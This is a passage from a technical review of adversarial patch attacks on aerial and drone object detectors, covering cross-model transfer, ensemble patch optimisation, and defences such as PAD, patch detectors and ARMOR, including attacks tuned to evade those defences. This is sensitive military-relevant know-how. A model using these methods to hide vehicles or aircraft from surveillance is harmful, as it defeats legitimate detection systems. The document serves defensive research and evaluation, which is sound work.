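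The patch made for YOLOv5l lowered AP on YOLOv5m by 22 points, which was 97% of the drop caused by the white-box patch, made for YOLOv5m itself. Among the four larger YOLOv5 models, this share was between 81% and 97% for every pair, so a difference in model size reduced a patch's effect only a little. A patch can transfer almost perfectly and still leave most aircraft detected, if the white-box patch is also weak. The YOLOv2 patch transferred poorly to Swin, where it reached only 20% of the white-box drop.

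Individual results in the table can change greatly with the pixel grid used to make the patch. Lian and colleagues also made every patch on a grid of 150 by 150 pixels instead of 50 by 50. On Faster R-CNN, the finer grid lowered the remaining AP for the YOLOv2 patch from 68.9% to 14.6%, which is lower than Faster R-CNN's own patch achieved on either grid. For the Swin patch, it raised the remaining AP from 29.6% to 75.0%. These changes of about 50 points, in opposite directions, came from a setting unrelated to the detectors' architectures. The YOLOv5n patch, which was weak in the table, lowered YOLOv5x's AP by 14 points on the finer grid instead of 4.

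Swin's AP never fell below 73% on either grid with a patch on the aircraft, whichever detector the patch was made for.

### Patches beside the aircraft

Lian and colleagues tested the same pairings with patches beside the aircraft, but without a noise control, so the only baseline is the 100% AP on clean images. In black-box tests, AP was between 34% and 75% with these patches, compared with 9% to 92% for patches on the aircraft.

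The lowest and highest figures in the narrower range come from the same two detectors. The YOLOv5l patch left Faster R-CNN at 34%, while the Faster R-CNN patch left YOLOv5l at 75%, so transfer in one direction is a poor guide to transfer in the other.

Patches made for other detectors worked better against Swin when placed beside the aircraft, leaving its AP between 58% and 69%, compared with 79% to 86% when they lay on the aircraft. Two of them did as well as Swin's own patch. The white-box advantage was large on YOLOv2, where the detector's own patch left an AP of 21% and no other patch left less than 45%. If these results hold up against a noise control, placing a patch beside the target would work better than placing it on the target against an unknown modern detector, but worse against YOLOv2.

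### Convolutional and transformer detectors

Results conflict on whether transformers are hard to fool with a patch made for another detector. The AP-PA table suggests they are. Patches made for YOLO models took 13 to 46 points off Faster R-CNN but only 3 to 8 off Swin, a transformer. In *AdvSerial* (2026), which tested patches on people seen from street cameras, patches made for YOLO models had a success rate of 4% to 30% on Faster R-CNN and 16% to 62% on the transformer detector D-DETR.

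Results for patches made for transformers also differ between the two studies. In *AdvSerial*, the D-DETR patch succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO models, whereas in AP-PA the Swin patch lowered AP by only 10 to 14 points on YOLOv3 and the YOLOv5 models. The numbers can't be compared directly, because *AdvSerial* measures success rates on people and AP-PA measures AP on aircraft, but the difference in order is hard to explain by the measure alone.

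Part of the explanation may be that "transformer detector" covers different designs. Swin Transformer extracts features from an image, and a separate detection head turns those features into boxes. D-DETR also uses a transformer to produce the boxes. Lian and colleagues do not name the head they attached to Swin. If it was a two-stage head like Faster R-CNN's, a common pairing, that would help explain why the Swin patch worked better on Faster R-CNN than Faster R-CNN's own patch did.

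Software is another possible cause, because detectors trained in one toolbox often share image scaling and other settings. Lian and colleagues used separate public code for each YOLO generation, but apparently used a common toolbox, MMDetection, for Faster R-CNN, SSD and Swin. Some of the apparent effect of architecture could therefore come from training settings.

None of the aerial tests discussed here covers open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever object a user describes in words. These detectors are usually trained on a far broader collection of images than DOTA, so a patch made for a DOTA detector would have to work despite differences in both training data and architecture.

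### One architecture, different training data

RAND's Mojave trial used four detectors with the same Faster R-CNN architecture, which differed only in whether the team had fine-tuned them and on which overhead images. The team ran all four on every image that contained a printed patch, so each patch was tested on the detector it was made for and on three others.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* reports that no printed patch worked on any of the detectors it tested. This is weak evidence about transfer, because a patch that fails on its own detector has no effect to carry over. The patches did work in digital tests, but those were white-box only, with each patch tested on the detector it was made for. Pasting each patch into the test images for the other three detectors would have measured the effect of training data without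 a drone or a printer.

Such a test would probably have favoured the attacker. The detectors shared their starting weights, and the team spent only one to eight hours of GPU time on each, so they presumably still shared many features. Two detectors trained from scratch on different datasets would be less alike. One of the four, the detector without overhead training, was also a poor surrogate. It had an mAP of 0.00 on clean COWC images, and the attack optimises against the detector's own predictions, so a patch made on it had few correct detections to suppress.

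The RAND team also mentions "edge" detectors, which it did not test. These run on low-power hardware such as a drone's own computer, so engineers make them smaller and round off their weights. An attacker who has the full-size model would have a close relative of the detector in use. The AP-PA results for model size suggest that the difference in size alone would weaken the patch only a little, but the AP-PA benchmark did not test rounded weights.

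### Old patches on newer versions of YOLO

Quaranta's (2025) thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, tested published patches on YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10. The targets were flying drones, photographed mostly from below or from the side, so this is not a study of aerial imagery. The test set had 100 images, and all measurements were digital.

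Quaranta tested ten patches from earlier papers: five from the TNO study of parked aircraft, four from the Leuven work on people, and the toaster sticker. He copied the images from the papers, enlarged them, and pasted each onto the centre of the drone at half the length of the shorter side of the drone's bounding box. The most effective patch came from the TNO study.

The table of these results seems to have its column headings in the wrong order. Each of the 100 images contains one drone, so recall can change only in steps of one point, and only the column headed "F1" does so. Recalculating F1 from the other columns confirms the swap. With the headings corrected, the best published patch lowered recall by 7 points on YOLOv5, 9 on YOLOv8 and 3 on YOLOv10, for the versions trained on real photographs. The thesis's remark that recall sometimes rose under attack would then be a mistake, because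 the figures that rose were for precision.

These small effects are about the same as those of a blank square. A white patch lowered recall by 10, 7 and 3 points on the same three detectors, so if Quaranta pasted it at a similar size, the published patterns contributed little or nothing. It is unclear why they contributed so little, because the YOLO version, the training images, the target, the relative size of the patch and the image file itself had all changed since the TNO team made its patches.

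Quaranta's own patches allow a better comparison between detector versions, because all three detectors were trained on the same photographs. He optimised one patch against each detector and tested each patch on all three. He then optimised a pattern that repeats across the drone's whole visible surface, which is camouflage rather than a patch in the usual sense. The table gives the fall in recall in percentage points.

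| Made for | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, YOLOv5 | **57** | 1 | 7 |
| One patch, YOLOv8 | 6 | **59** | 2 |
| One patch, YOLOv10 | 5 | 5 | **26** |
| One patch, random noise | 12 | 4 | −1 |
| Repeated pattern, YOLOv5 | **63** | 40 | 30 |
| Repeated pattern, YOLOv8 | 49 | **54** | 29 |
| Repeated pattern, YOLOv10 | 47 | 36 | **41** |
| Repeated pattern, random noise | 34 | 23 | 17 |

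The single patches barely transferred between YOLO versions. A patch that made YOLOv8 miss more than half the drones had less effect on YOLOv5 than random noise did. In the AP-PA benchmark, by contrast, patches transferred well between sizes of YOLOv5 and from YOLOv3 to YOLOv5. A patch that works on one YOLO detector therefore may not work on another. YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 use redesigned feature layers and detection heads, while the sizes of YOLOv5 share one design.

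The repeated patterns seem to transfer well, and Quaranta concludes that spreading the signal over the surface greatly improves transfer. But much of the effect comes from simply covering the surface. The patterns beat repeated noise by 24 to 31 points on the detector they were made for and by 12 to 17 points on the other two versions. They kept about half of their advantage, which is still better than the single patches did.

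Van Etten's study and the other aerial studies used objects seen against roads, roofs and grass. A drone against a clear sky is a simpler scene, in which a detector may rely almost entirely on outline. Quaranta's thesis is therefore useful evidence about YOLO versions but weak evidence about vehicles seen from above. His results cover only the YOLO family, and he names Faster R-CNN and transformer detectors as the next step.

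### Rerunning an attack is not transfer

A method that succeeds on many detectors may have needed a new patch for each one. In *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023) attacked Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, FCOS and YOLOv4 on the overhead image datasets DOTA and DIOR. They tested three of the four with two different feature extractors each, for a total of seven detectors.

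What they call a patch is a faint change to selected areas of one particular image. They divide each object's box into a grid, blank out one cell at a time and measure the change in the attack's loss. With $x$ for the image and $x_j$ for the same image with cell $j$ masked, the importance of the cell is

$$FOD_j = L(x) - L(x_j)$$

The method alters only the cells with the highest values, within a fixed limit on how much any pixel may change. Because it works from each detector's final boxes and scores instead of its internal layers, it can be applied to very different architectures. But every image needs its own perturbation, calculated with the gradients of the detector under attack, so nobody could print one in advance and lay it on an aircraft. The method's success on seven detectors shows that it is general, but not that a perturbation made for one detector would work on another.

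An attack can also count as successful without hiding the aircraft. The loss pushes each predicted box away from its original position, and the attack succeeds if the class changes or the new box has an IoU below 0.5 with the old one. Shifting a 40-pixel-square box sideways by 14 pixels is enough. At 30 centimetres per pixel, that is about four metres, and an analyst who received the shifted box would still see the aircraft in it.

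### Training one patch on several detectors

The usual way to improve transfer is to optimise one pattern against several surrogates at once, which is known as ensemble training. With $K$ detectors and $L_k$ for the detection part of the loss on detector $k$, the program minimises

$$L(P) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(P) + \delta\cdot NPS(P) + \gamma\cdot TV(P)$$

When a patch is trained against several surrogate detectors, the gradient is an average over them, so changes that help against all of them have more effect than changes that help against only one. If the surrogates are varied enough, the pattern should rely on features that most detectors share, probably including detectors it was not trained on.

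Most of the evidence comes from research on hiding people and on driving. Adhikari and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which patches for hiding people, trained on several detectors, also worked on other networks. They suggest the same could be done for aircraft but did not try it. Lian and colleagues made a separate patch for each of their ten detectors. In the driving research, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* also describes training on diverse detectors as a way to make patches work on unseen models. However, it reports that T-SEA transferred best among earlier methods, and T-SEA trains on a single detector, varying the training to imitate an ensemble.

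Training a patch on several detectors takes more computing time, because every step needs a pass through each detector. The TNO team needed about 30 hours for one patch against YOLOv2, so three detectors of similar size would take about 90. The patch will also usually be weaker on each detector than one made for that detector alone, because it has few pixels to adjust and the changes cancel where the detectors' gradients point in opposite directions.

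The average loss can also hide a failure on one detector. If three detectors give a patched aircraft scores of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, the average is 0.30, the same as if all three gave 0.30. But at a threshold of 0.5, the third detector still finds the aircraft in the first case, while all three miss it in the second. A fair test therefore gives separate results for each detector and includes at least one that was not used to train the patch, as Brown and colleagues did with their fifth network.

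Quaranta instead combined the three patches already made for YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 into one mosaic that covered the drone, without further optimisation. Recall fell by 42, 35 and 34 points on the three detectors, compared with 39, 31 and 34 for the best of the earlier patterns, each of which repeated a single patch. The gain is at most four drones in 100 images, though Quaranta reads it as strong support for combining patches. Part of the gain may also come from smaller tiles, since the mosaic used a six-by-six grid instead of three by three. The mosaic included a patch made for each of the three detectors, so the test did not measure whether it works on others.

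## Detecting the patch and hardening the detector

Defenders rarely know which patch will appear in the footage, but they can search for patches in general, because a pattern strong enough to mislead one network is usually distinctive enough for another to detect.

### A detector for ten known patches

Van Etten, at IQT Labs, tested whether a detector could learn to find the patches themselves. He pasted ten published patches, taken from the Leuven study of people and the TNO study of aircraft, into 1,667 tiles from RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft. According to his summary, *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, he randomised each patch's size and position. He then trained a YOLO variant for overhead images to recognise each patch as its own class. On 1,029 other tiles, it found the patches with an F1 score of 0.999 out of 1.

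The detector had seen all ten patterns in training, so the test shows that a defender can recognise a patch already in a library. It gives little evidence about new patches. Van Etten also pasted the patches in digitally, with exact colours and no glare or haze.

### Twenty-four patches on drone images

Van Etten next tried to make patches that are harder to spot, using drone images from VisDrone and a detector for cars, vans, trucks and buses. Without patches, the detector's F1 averaged 0.55 over the four classes. He optimised 24 patches that differed in size, colour, loss and opacity.

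Earlier studies had replaced the image completely wherever the patch lay. Van Etten mixed the two. With $x$ for the original pixel, $P$ for the patch pixel and $\alpha$ for the opacity, the new pixel is

$$x^* = \alpha P + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

The patch is opaque at $\alpha = 1$ and invisible at $\alpha = 0$. At an opacity of 0.4, a red patch pixel of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) becomes pink, (0.90, 0.58, 0.58), on a white car and dark red, (0.42, 0.10, 0.10), on a black one. Ordinary paper is opaque, so an attacker would need something like tinted film to blend the patch with the car's color outdoors.

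The patches lowered the mean vehicle F1 from 0.55 to 0.38. Larger and more opaque patches worked better. The reduction in F1 had a correlation of 0.83 with patch size and 0.76 with opacity. There was no random-noise control, so part of the effect must come from covering the vehicles.

Van Etten then trained a second detector to find the patches, using ten of the 24 for training and testing it on all of them. Its mean F1 was 0.68, 24% above the 0.55 that the vehicle detector reached on vehicles without patches. For 19 of the 24, the patch was easier to detect than an unpatched vehicle. Apart from two exceptions, the 14 patches left out of training had a mean F1 of 0.73, against 0.75 for the ten training patches. But all 24 came from the same program and the same vehicle detector, so the unseen patches probably resembled the training patches.

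Van Etten scored each patch as camouflage by the higher of vehicle F1 and patch F1, since detecting either one reveals the vehicle. By this measure, only four patches made vehicles harder to find than they were without a patch, and two of those four barely hid them, with a vehicle F1 of 0.49. Taking the higher score favors the attacker, because the two detectors may catch different vehicles. If one finds 25% of them and the other 13%, and their errors are independent, together they find 35%.

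Van Etten concludes that small, translucent patches make the best camouflage overall, citing correlations of −0.76 between the combined score and opacity and −0.83 between the combined score and size. These negative values would mean that large, opaque patches are harder to find, the opposite of his conclusion. They also have the same magnitudes as the vehicle-only correlations, so he probably printed those again with the sign reversed. Recalculating from his tables gives correlations for the combined score of about 0.46 with size and −0.05 with opacity, or 0.81 and 0.44 without the two exceptional patches. The tables therefore support small patches but only weakly support translucent ones.

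### The two black-and-white patches

Two black-and-white patches were exceptions. The patch detector's F1 was only 0.13 and 0.12 on them, but they still hid vehicles. One of them lowered the vehicle F1 to 0.25, the lowest of all 24.

In Van Etten's own list, two of the ten patches used to train the patch detector have "gray" in their names. This contradicts his suspicion that the detector missed the two exceptions mainly because they were greyscale and its training patches were coloured. The detector found those two training patches with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.82, and it scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on four other "gray" patches that were absent from training. The table sets the two exceptions beside patches of similar size and opacity.

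| Patch | Share of vehicle covered | Opacity | Vehicle F1 | Patch F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First black-and-white patch | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Colour patch from the same "tiny" series | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Second black-and-white patch | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| "Gray" patch used in training | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Size, opacity and membership in the "tiny" series don't explain the exceptions either, which leaves the combination of "tiny" and "gray". These patches are not small on the vehicle, so "tiny" may mean that they are stored with few pixels. A coarse black-and-white pattern could pass for a windscreen, a sunroof or a shadow. Training the patch detector on one of the two patches and testing it on the other would show whether the gap is easy to close.

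Retraining defences on a larger, more varied set of patches has helped on photographs of people, but how much depends on the defence. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) made 94 patches with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors, and used them to compare defences and to retrain some of them. They then tested the retrained defences on a cloak pattern left out of training. The person detector's AP rose from 4% to 71% with one defence, but only from 18% to 22% with another.

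Making a patch less conspicuous usually makes it less effective. The TNO team's less colourful patch hid aircraft much less well than its colourful one. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, undefended detectors kept an AP above 70% against patches made to look like pictures of dogs, compared with 34% to 44% against three conspicuous designs. Van Etten's black-and-white patches are an exception to this pattern too, so those tests are worth repeating.

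### Locating and masking odd regions

A defender without a library can look for regions that don't fit their surroundings. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, built a method that needs no training on patches. It has five steps:

1. It slides a window over the image and measures how much the pixels in each window reveal about the pixels in the windows above, below, left and right.
2. It compresses the image again as a JPEG and measures how much each area changes.
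3. It scales the two maps to the same range, averages them, sets the lowest 80% of values to zero and removes small specks.
4. A general-purpose segmentation network, SAM (Segment Anything Model), outlines every region in the image, and the program keeps the regions that the map covers by more than half.
5. It fills those regions with black and passes the image to the detector.

The first step uses mutual information. For windows $A$ and $B$,

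$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of positions at which a pixel in $A$ has value $a$ and its counterpart in $B$ has value $b$. If half the pixels in each window are bright and they sit in the same positions, the mutual information is one bit. If the positions are unrelated, it is zero. A patch should share little information with the road or roof around it. (As printed, the formula gives such areas a low value while the third step keeps high values, so the program presumably inverts the map.)

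The second step relies on the patch having a different processing history from the rest of the photograph. A digitally pasted patch does, because it was not compressed together with the scene. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this clue is weaker for a printed patch, which is photographed and compressed with everything around it.

On photographs of people, PAD raised YOLOv3's mAP under one printable patch from 44% to 86%, and it changed the mAP on clean images by less than half a point on each of three detectors. In a public set of 1,011 photographs of printed patches that cause false detections, it reduced the attack's success rate to about 2%.

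Zheng and colleagues compared PAD with other defences, again on detecting people. SAC, from *Segment and Complete* (2022), trains a network to outline patches. Ad-YOLO adds "patch" to the classes of an ordinary detector, and NAPGuard is a separate patch detector. NutNet masks the parts of an image that a network trained on clean images fails to reconstruct, and DIFFender uses an image-generating model to locate and repair the patched area. The AP on clean images comes from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025).

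| Defence | AP, no patch | Mean AP, with patches | Lowest AP, with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 30.7% | not given |
| SAC | 92.7% | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.7% | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| NAPGuard | 92.7% | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| PAD | 91.4% | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NutNet | 89.4% | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| DIFFender | 86.6% | 56.2% | 12.0% |

How accurately a defence located patches was a poor measure of how well it worked. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet restored more detections with masks that matched the patches only moderately well. PAD sometimes masked people along with the patches, which reduced its performance in tests with printed patches.

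PAD is also slow, taking about 30 seconds per image in the benchmark, where images are 416 pixels square. A single Gaofen-2 satellite frame, cut into overlapping tiles of 1,024 pixels, makes about 1,200 tiles. Even if the larger tiles took no longer, PAD would need about ten hours per frame.

Aerial images also make the patch harder to find. JPEG compresses images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. At 15 centimetres per pixel, the Adelaide roof sheet covers about 8 by 6 pixels, so one block can contain the whole patch and some of the car. The closest evidence comes from high-resolution driving images, where targets are often small. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports that PAD often missed the patch in these images or found only a small part of it, and sometimes masked background buildings instead. On two of four driving datasets, the attack succeeded more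 often after PAD was applied than before. NAPGuard's AP for finding patches fell by half.

### Masking a car's roof

Filling a patch with black removes its pattern but leaves part of the car covered. Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, measured the effect of covering alone. They attacked seven small vehicle detectors on VisDrone with patches that covered 20% of each vehicle's box. Optimised patches hid 84% of the vehicles that the detectors found without patches, random patches hid 55% and plain grey ones hid 53%. Even if a masking defence finds every patch, the detector could therefore still miss about half of these vehicles.

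Pathak and colleagues instead try to restore what lies under the patch. They paste ordinary textures over parts of training images, and a small network learns to reconstruct the hidden pixels. Training requires no adversarial patches, and a drone's operator can change the detector without retraining the network. The method lowered the attack's success by about 30% on average and increased processing by about 4%. If that means 30 percentage points, the patches still hid 54% of the vehicles, at least as many as a grey square hid with no defence.

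Wang and colleagues tested PAD on the Adelaide side street, placing it in front of a detector they had fine-tuned on photographs of that street. A patch made for an older version of the detector had lowered the cars' average score from 0.96 to 0.36, and PAD raised it to 0.48. In one example PAD located only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had masked. A defence based on JPEG compression reached only 0.42, probably because the smoothness term in the attack's loss leaves little fine detail for compression to remove.

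### Training on patched images

The alternative to cleaning the image is to train the detector so that a patch no longer misleads it. In adversarial training, engineers optimise a new patch against the current network at each step and then adjust the network's weights to resist it. With $\theta$ for the weights, $J$ for the ordinary training loss and $x^*$ for an image with patch $P$ pasted in, the goal is

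$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\max_P\ J(h_\theta(x^*),y)\Big]$$

If the inner search takes ten steps, each training step needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one. *PBCAT* (2025) describes the computation needed to extend earlier patch training from classifiers to detectors as prohibitive. Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training on their 780 street photographs and dropped it because it was unstable and gave bad results.

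Their own method, ARMOR, uses random patches, which take almost no computation to make. The first phase fine-tunes the detector as usual. The second blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and pastes a square of random colours onto each car. The third mixes these images with photographs that keep their backgrounds. The table shows how each part changes the average score the detector gives the cars. The last column gives the detector's AP without a patch.

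| Training | No patch | Patch made for the old detector | Patch made for the retrained detector | AP, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street photographs with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| plus random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| plus blacked-out backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| plus the mixed phase (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Blacking out the background helped most against the strongest attack, but it also produced many false alarms because the detector had learned to treat anything not black as a car. The mixed phase removed these false alarms.

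On this street, ARMOR reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. The average score fell from 0.96 to 0.92, which leaves nearly every car far above a threshold of 0.5. The loss was larger when the test differed from the training photographs. Wang and colleagues filmed palm-sized toy cars in motion, without patches, and the cars scored 0.65 on average with ARMOR, compared with 0.95 with ordinary fine-tuning. An operator who adopted ARMOR could miss fast-moving cars that nobody had tried to hide. When the toys carried printed patches, ARMOR did better, scoring 0.59 against 0.23 for ordinary fine-tuning.

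### Several frames, other sensors and an analyst

Video lets a defender compare detections across frames. The defense in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) compares the detector's output for each frame with its output for an earlier one. If an object has vanished without explanation, the defense traces which pixels were responsible. Mu designed it for cars on the road. Woo and Lee recommend similar checks for aerial video, along with a search for abnormal patterns on vehicles, but they tested neither.

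The comparison only works if the detector sometimes finds the vehicle. A parked car that was already patched when the drone arrived might never appear in a reference frame. But printed patches often fail in some frames, and a program can add up these brief detections. Suppose the detector finds a patched car in 10% of frames, at 25 frames a second, and the program reports any spot with at least three detections in a second. If the frames were independent, it would report the car in 46% of seconds. A spot with false alarms in 1% of frames would be reported in only 0.2% of seconds. Real frames are far from independent, so the gain would be smaller, though the frames would differ more if the drone circled the car.

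Other sensors offer another check. *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection* proposes a pipeline for optical, infrared and radar images that sets its weights according to the weather. It notes that attacks exist on each kind of sensor, but an attacker would need to fool all three at once.

All of these methods can pass suspicious images to an analyst for review, but how well that works depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose one tile in 10,000 contains a patch, and a patch detector finds every one but also flags 0.1% of clean tiles. In a million tiles, the analyst gets 100 real patches and about 1,000 false alarms. That rate of false alarms may be acceptable for an important airfield but unworkable for a whole country. Van Etten's F1 scores aren't enough to predict the analyst's workload, because F1 depends on how common patches are in the test images.

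### When the attacker anticipates the defence

Every patch in Van Etten's study was optimised only to fool the vehicle detector. An attacker who expects a patch detector can include it in the optimisation. With $S$ for the vehicle detector's objectness scores, $D(P)$ for the patch detector's score and $\lambda$ for a weight, a simple version of the loss is

$$L(P) = \max(S) + \lambda\,D(P)$$

If a colour change lowers the vehicle's score by 0.05 but raises the patch detector's by 0.08, the optimiser with $\lambda = 1$ now rejects a change it would have accepted before. The resulting patch will usually hide the vehicle less well, as with patches trained on several detectors. Defenders need to know how much less, but no aerial study discussed here has measured this for a separate patch detector.

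Zheng and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on person detection. They added the outputs of Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard to the attack's loss. For SAC, NutNet and three other defences, they repeated the attacks that each defence's own designers had devised against it. Many of the defences lost much of their effect, and SAC was easy to bypass. PAD, DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi held up comparatively well. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Zmask and Jedi did so because they look for properties an attack needs in order to work, such as unusually strong activity inside the network.

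The optimiser could not compute a gradient through PAD's segmentation step, so Zheng and colleagues attacked PAD indirectly, by requiring the patch to resemble its surroundings. PAD's result may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence. An attacker could instead train a network to imitate PAD and optimise the patch against that network.

The best aerial evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who optimised patches against ARMOR itself. The cars' average score was 0.62 under their main attack. It was 0.52 when they lowered the mean score of all detections instead of the highest one, and 0.48 when they started from random colours instead of an existing patch. At a threshold of 0.5, an average of 0.62 means the detector finds at least 24% of the cars, but an average of 0.48 is possible even if it finds none. The true share may be much higher.

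PAD and the JPEG defence faced a slightly easier test than ARMOR, because Wang and colleagues optimised the patch against the fine-tuned detector without the defence in front of it. Average scores with these defences still fell to 0.30 or lower, so ARMOR's lead over them is probably real.

Wang and colleagues also tested ARMOR against a patch laid around the car and made for the old detector, and ARMOR kept an average score of 0.78. They did not optimise such a patch against ARMOR, because that would have taken over 600 times as much computing as a roof patch. They printed only patches made for the old detector, so no printed aerial patch has yet been tested against a defence that the patch's maker knew about.
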